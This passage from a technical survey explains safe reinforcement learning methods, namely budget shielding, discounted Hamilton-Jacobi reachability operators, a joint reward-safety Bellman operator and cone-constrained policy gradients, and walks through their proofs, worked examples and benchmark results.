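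If the critic is exact, Q_b(s, a) equals the immediate cost plus the average of Q_b(s′). The immediate cost plus the average new budget therefore equals y, and the shield keeps the average y within x. Because this holds at every step, the expected total cost is at most the starting budget, whatever actions the learner proposes.

If the critic's error is at most Δ everywhere, Q_b(s, a) and Q_b(s′) can each be wrong by Δ, so each step can add up to 2Δ. With a cost discount factor γ_c, these errors add up to 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), and the bound is

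expected cost ≤ x₀/γ_c + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c).

This version is from the appendix proof. The main text has x₀ instead of x₀/γ_c, but a designer can start from x₀ = γ_c d0 to be safe. The starting budget must also be large enough for the backup policy, by the critic's estimate.

The bound does not depend on the learner's quality, but it requires a very accurate critic. The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, so the error term is 400Δ. Keeping the excess below 1 requires the critic to be accurate to within 0.0025 in every state and for every action, including those the agent has never tried. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest, as future work, a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

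Exploration adds another term to the formula for expected cost. If the agent ignores the shield 1% of the time and the highest cost per step is 1, this term can be as large as 134, while the experiments used cost budgets of 5 and 10.

### Why random transitions cost reward

ProSh gives every possible next state the same spare budget. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one next state, so the agent can distribute its budget freely by choosing y for each action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, in this case, some shielded policy gets at least as much reward as the best feasible policy if the starting budget includes a small allowance for the critic's error.

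When transitions are random, the agent can earn more by saving its budget for the outcomes where taking a risk brings the most reward. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent meets a shortcut worth 1 or one worth 3, each through a hazard of cost 1, and the total budget is 0.2. ProSh allows the agent to take either shortcut with probability 0.2, for an average reward of 0.4. The best policy takes only the shortcut worth 3, with probability 0.4 when it appears, and earns an average of 0.6 for the same expected cost of 0.2.

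An earlier method, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), does find this policy because it lets the agent choose a separate risk limit for each possible next state, here 0 and 0.4. The method caps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state and requires knowing the transition probabilities that govern safety. The extra choices also make learning harder. When Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with RECREG on four tasks with known transition probabilities, it earned less reward on all four, including 19.0 against 26.3 on a grid task.

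### ProSh's experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per method. The budget was 5 on the two Goal tasks and 10 on the other four. ProSh stayed within budget throughout training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a few steps on the two Circle tasks. The Lagrangian methods and the trust-region methods CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the budget on most tasks.

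The Goal tasks were harder. On PointGoal, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but it got less reward than CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit. On CarGoal, its average cost stayed within the limit, but the average plus the standard deviation did not. PPO with Sauté was safe on both tasks but got almost no reward, although on Hopper it was safe and got the highest reward of any method. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not measure the critic's error, so it is unclear from the tests how much of ProSh's safety the bound accounts for.

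## Building safety into the Bellman equation

The methods described so far add up constraint costs or penalties along a run. Control engineers often instead measure how close the system comes to failure at its worst moment. This measure has its own Bellman operator, and some recent methods combine it with the task reward in a single equation.

### The smallest margin along the way

The designer first gives each state a safety margin g(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the width of the robot. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin the system meets along the best trajectory from s:

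V(s) = max over policies of min( g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), … ), starting from s₀ = s.

In a finite deterministic problem, V(s) is zero or positive exactly when s is in the viability kernel. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes such values by solving a differential equation on a grid. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have tried to learn the values instead.

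The smallest margin from s is either the current one or the smallest one still to come, so

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

A three-state example shows why this equation is hard to learn from. A car on the road (margin 2) can stay there or enter a skid (margin 1). A skid always ends at the wall (margin −1), where the car remains. The true values are 2 for road and −1 for both skid and wall. But the equation for road is V = min{2, max(V, −1)}, and every number from −1 to 2 solves it. A first guess of 0 for road stays at 0 however often the agent updates it. Two different guesses in this range never get closer together, so the operator is not a contraction.

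Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already used discounting to turn a reachability problem into a contraction. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then brought a similar idea to learning algorithms. Their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

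According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

The contraction proof adds one step to the proof for the ordinary Bellman operator. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most Δ, so do their averages over next states and the maxima of those averages over actions. The added step takes the minimum of each maximum with the same number g(s), which cannot widen the gap. The term (1 − γ)g(s) cancels, and multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γΔ.

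With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0 everywhere, the updates in the example are:

| Updates | Road | Skid | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.542 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.30 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Limit | 2 | −0.8 | −1 |

On the second update, for instance, the value for road becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Each update shrinks the value's distance from 2 by 10%.

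The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that temporal difference learning, which corrects value estimates from single steps, needs this property to guarantee convergence to a unique solution. Fisac and colleagues checked their Q-learning results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

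### What discounting does to the safe set

Skid has a value of −0.8 instead of −1 because the discounted equation mixes in its own positive margin. If the car skids for n steps before hitting the wall, the value at the start of the skid is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for skids of seven or more steps, so a state that inevitably leads to a crash looks safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens for skids of 69 or more steps. The error always overstates safety, because the current margin is never lower than the minimum it is mixed with.

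*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this kind of discounting as ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the problem by multiplying each future margin by a discount, which cannot change its sign. They prove that the resulting operator is a contraction in continuous time. They treat the task of reaching a target, and note that avoiding a failure set is analogous. In discrete time, the avoidance version is

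V(s) = min{ g(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }.

A state n steps from the wall now has the value −γⁿ, which is always negative. But positive margins also shrink with time, so every state from which the car can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 0. The boundary is correct in theory, but even a small downward error in a learned estimate makes a safe state look unsafe.

### Capping the task value

A reachability value identifies safe states but does not help the agent with its task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two goals in a joint value Q. They also include an adversary that disturbs the system after seeing the agent's action, which these formulas leave out:

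Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ], Y(s, a) }.

Y(s, a), the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, caps the task value. If the margin and the cap are both too high to have an effect, the right side becomes r + γE[max Q], the ordinary Bellman update. If an action leads to failure and Y is strongly negative, Q is also negative, however much reward the action earns.

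In the shortcut example, let the margin be −1 at hazard and 1 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The safety value of the shortcut is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Its joint value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.62, while slow is worth 0, so the agent chooses slow. As with other bans on entering hazard, the agent earns nothing. A worst-case margin has no budget, so this method cannot produce the policy that takes the shortcut one time in five.

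Rao and colleagues prove that the update of Y is a contraction for a fixed policy, by the same argument as for Fisac's equation. They also prove that the update of Q is a contraction for a fixed Y. The reward and the cap are the same for any two guesses of Q, so taking the minimum cannot widen the gap between them.

However, the agent has to learn Q and Y together. Y depends on the policy, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q. Suppose a state has two actions with joint values of 5.00 and 4.99, but the first leads to a safety value of 3 and the second to −3. Raising the second estimate by 0.02 changes the agent's choice, and the safety values of earlier states can jump by almost 6. A contraction cannot turn a tiny change into a large one, so where such a jump changes the cap, the combined update is not a contraction and Banach's theorem does not apply.

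### Learning at two speeds

Rao and colleagues instead let the agent learn Y faster than Q. At update n, the safety estimate Y moves a fraction βₙ of the distance to its target, and the joint estimate Q moves a fraction αₙ. Both fractions shrink towards zero, slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough that the noise averages out. αₙ/βₙ must also go to zero. For example, αₙ = 1/n and βₙ = 1/n^0.6 satisfy these conditions, and after 100,000 updates αₙ is 1% of βₙ.

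Q changes much more slowly than Y, so Y can approach the safety value of the current policy, and updates to Q use a nearly correct cap. This two-timescale argument is standard when the fast quantity's limit changes smoothly with the slow one. Here, Y's limit can jump as Q changes, and when two actions tie, the agent may keep switching between them so that Y never converges. The proof therefore considers a set of possible safety estimates for each Q and averages the updates of Q over the time Y spends in different parts of that set.

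The conclusion is that Q converges to a set, meaning that its distance from the set goes to zero but Q may keep changing within it. Every function in the set has the correct values for actions that are certain to stay in the viability kernel. The values of actions that might leave the kernel only have to be negative enough, and they can keep drifting without affecting the agent's choices in the kernel.

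### The conditions for safety and optimality

The safety theorem starts from estimates that already separate safe and unsafe actions. In every state of the kernel, actions certain to keep the agent in the kernel have a joint value of at least 0, and all others have a joint value of at most −κ, for some positive κ. An agent that picks the action with the highest value then stays in the kernel. Rao and colleagues prove that if Q starts close enough to values separated in this way, the averaged learning process brings it closer to them at an exponential rate.

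The theorem does not establish that an agent with arbitrary initial estimates will ever get close to a safe configuration. The optimality theorem has the same gap, because it assumes that the estimates end up near a safe configuration and remain bounded. Under those assumptions, the agent reaches the highest return of any policy that stays in the kernel. Rao and colleagues also note that safety during training would need a safe start and a safe way of exploring.

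The theorem also assumes that the safety estimate is clearly negative for every action that might leave the kernel. Long delays before failure can violate this assumption, as in the long skid. Small risks can too, because the safety equation averages over next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with a safety value of −1 in 1% of cases and otherwise to one with a value of 1. The average is 0.98, so an action that sometimes leads to failure looks almost perfectly safe. The theorem therefore excludes many problems with rare accidents.

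### Rewards and metres on one scale

The joint equation compares a sum of rewards with a single margin, which may be in metres. Suppose two routes are safe. The first has a return of 50 and a smallest margin of 0.2, and the second has a return of 5 and a smallest margin of 1. The caps reduce the routes' values to roughly 0.2 and 1, so the agent picks the second route despite its lower return.

The remedy is to multiply all margins by a large number K. In this example the agent picks the better route once K exceeds 25, and the cap has no effect at all from K = 250. Rao and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and R_max, it is enough in general to use

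K* = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ),

where δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any policy staying in the kernel has in any kernel state. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and δ = 0.01, K* is 10,100. If δ is zero, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough. The loss then still vanishes as K grows, as long as the agent can come close to the best return while keeping a small distance from the boundary.

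Once K reaches K*, the cap never affects a safe action. The joint equation is then the ordinary Bellman equation restricted to actions that stay in the kernel, and the scaled safety value acts as a large penalty on actions that leave it. K therefore works much like the size of a failure penalty and is just as awkward to choose.

### Tests of the joint operator

Rao and colleagues first solved a small problem exactly. An agent pushes an object along a line and must keep its position between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at 1.2. A grid of 60,379 states and nine actions made the optimum computable. The table gives the return each method lost relative to the best safe policy:

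| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |
| Task values, unsafe actions removed | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Safety filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |

None of the methods caused a violation. The method in the fourth row picks the best safe action according to values computed without regard to safety, and it beat the joint method at K = 10,000. The filter switches to the safest action whenever the task policy selects an unsafe one. The benchmark optimum came from removing unsafe actions before computing the task values, which requires no K.

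The larger tests used JointSAC, a neural-network version built on soft actor-critic, on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot. Rao and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each trained policy on 300 episodes. Four of the tasks show the range of results, with the average number of violations per episode in brackets:

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
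|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) |

JointSAC never averaged more than 0.03 violations per episode. Its reward was higher than the filter's on 10 of the 11 tasks and the highest of all five methods on six. On four of the other five tasks, every method with a higher reward also had more violations.

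These are good results, but the theorems do not explain them. For each task, Rao and colleagues chose the largest K that caused neither violations nor instability (between 200 and 1,200), so they tuned it on the quantity they were measuring. The safety estimate learned twice as fast as the joint estimate throughout training, whereas the proof requires this ratio to grow without limit. Rao and colleagues also raised the safety discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 during training. In a separate test, increasing K from 200 to 2,000 generally raised the reward and left safety about the same, but training on Walker2d became unstable at high values.

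### A risk function that is zero only for safe policies

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, keep reward and safety apart and combine them only when they update the policy. Each state has an unsafety u(s), which is 0 if the state satisfies all constraints and rises towards 1 as the violation grows. The risk of following policy π is

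F(s) = u(s) + γ (1 − u(s)) E[ F(s′) ].

Here u(s) works like a probability that the run ends in s, so violations after the first serious one count for less. F always lies between 0 and 1.

F(s) is zero exactly when the policy, starting from s, has zero probability of ever violating a constraint. This is because all the terms in the sum are non-negative, and a first violation after n steps adds γⁿ times its unsafety, which is positive. In the skid example, let the unsafety of the wall be 0.6 and γ = 0.9. The risk at the wall is then 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.94. It is 0.84 in the skid, and 0 on the road if the policy stays there. A longer skid would have a lower risk, but never zero. Risk depends on the current policy, so a state counts as risky if this policy can violate a constraint from it, even if another policy could stay safe.

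The operator is a contraction because, if two guesses differ by at most Δ, the unsafety cancels and the updated guesses differ by at most γ(1 − u(s))Δ, which is at most γΔ. The proof only concerns evaluating a given policy, so the operator has no minimum or maximum, and policy and risk are not coupled as they are in the joint equation.

The software uses a smoothed measure of violations that is slightly positive even in safe states, so Hao and colleagues count a state as safe if its risk is below a small threshold. The risk from a distant failure can also be below this threshold.

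### Updates that improve return and risk

One gradient with respect to the policy parameters θ gives the direction that raises the return fastest, and another gives the direction that most quickly lowers the average risk at the start. If the angle between these directions is more than 90 degrees, moving in one undoes some of the progress in the other. Hao and colleagues' algorithm, CCPO, removes the part of each direction that opposes the other, then adds the remainders with positive weights. The possible sums form a cone, which gives the algorithm its name.

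Suppose the return direction is (1, 0) and the risk direction is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which does not change the return to first order. CCPO removes the part of each direction that opposes the other, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It then weights these by 0.59 and 0.41, favoring the direction whose original gradient was shorter. The result is about (0.29, 0.71), which improves both return and risk.

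They prove that such an update raises the return and lowers the risk if the step size is below 1/(2L), where L is an upper bound on how fast either gradient can change. This holds unless the direction that raises the return and the direction that lowers the risk are exactly opposite. When they are almost exactly opposite, CCPO follows only the direction that lowers the risk. In the shortcut example, the only parameter is the probability of taking the shortcut, so the directions are always opposite and CCPO reduces that probability to zero.

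The finite-step theorem states that, after a bounded number of updates, the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of its minimum and stays there. The policy then reaches a point where no small change would noticeably raise the return without raising the risk. That policy may not be the best safe one, and the minimum risk may be above zero. Halving the tolerances for risk and return can multiply the bound on the number of updates in the first phase by 64.

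The proof requires exact gradients and assumes that the risk gradient is large whenever the risk is well above its minimum. This assumption rules out poor local minima. Hao and colleagues cite a result of this form for finite problems with a separate parameter for each state and action, but it does not cover neural networks.

### Results for CCPO

In the first test, a car had to brake before reaching an obstacle, a task for which Hao and colleagues could compute the optimum. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and another constrained method, CUP, each failed from at least one starting state.

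They then trained each method five times on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The comparison includes PCRPO, which also projects conflicting gradients, and FRI, which learns the region where a policy is safe. The table gives the violation rate, with the return in brackets, over the last tenth of training:

| Task | CCPO | PCRPO | FRI | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% (23.7) | 42.8% (22.0) | 4.8% (18.1) | 50.2% (22.4) |
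| CarGoal | 0.5% (28.6) | 11.9% (24.9) | 6.6% (30.7) | 46.9% (12.7) |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% (25.1) | 16.8% (8.8) | 8.3% (10.1) | 4.8% (25.7) |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% (13.9) | 6.6% (15.2) | 83.6% (25.9) | 26.1% (17.7) |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and came within 0.2 percentage points of the lowest on PointGoal, usually without losing much return. The exception was RacecarGoal, where three other methods earned higher returns but violated the constraints more often. The comparison with CPO is hard to interpret because CPO limits the average cost, so a positive budget would permit some violations, and Hao and colleagues do not give the budget they used. PCRPO is the closest comparison because it also handles conflicts by projection. However, it differs from CCPO in both its safety signal and its weights, so the results do not separate the benefit of the risk function from that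 of the cone.
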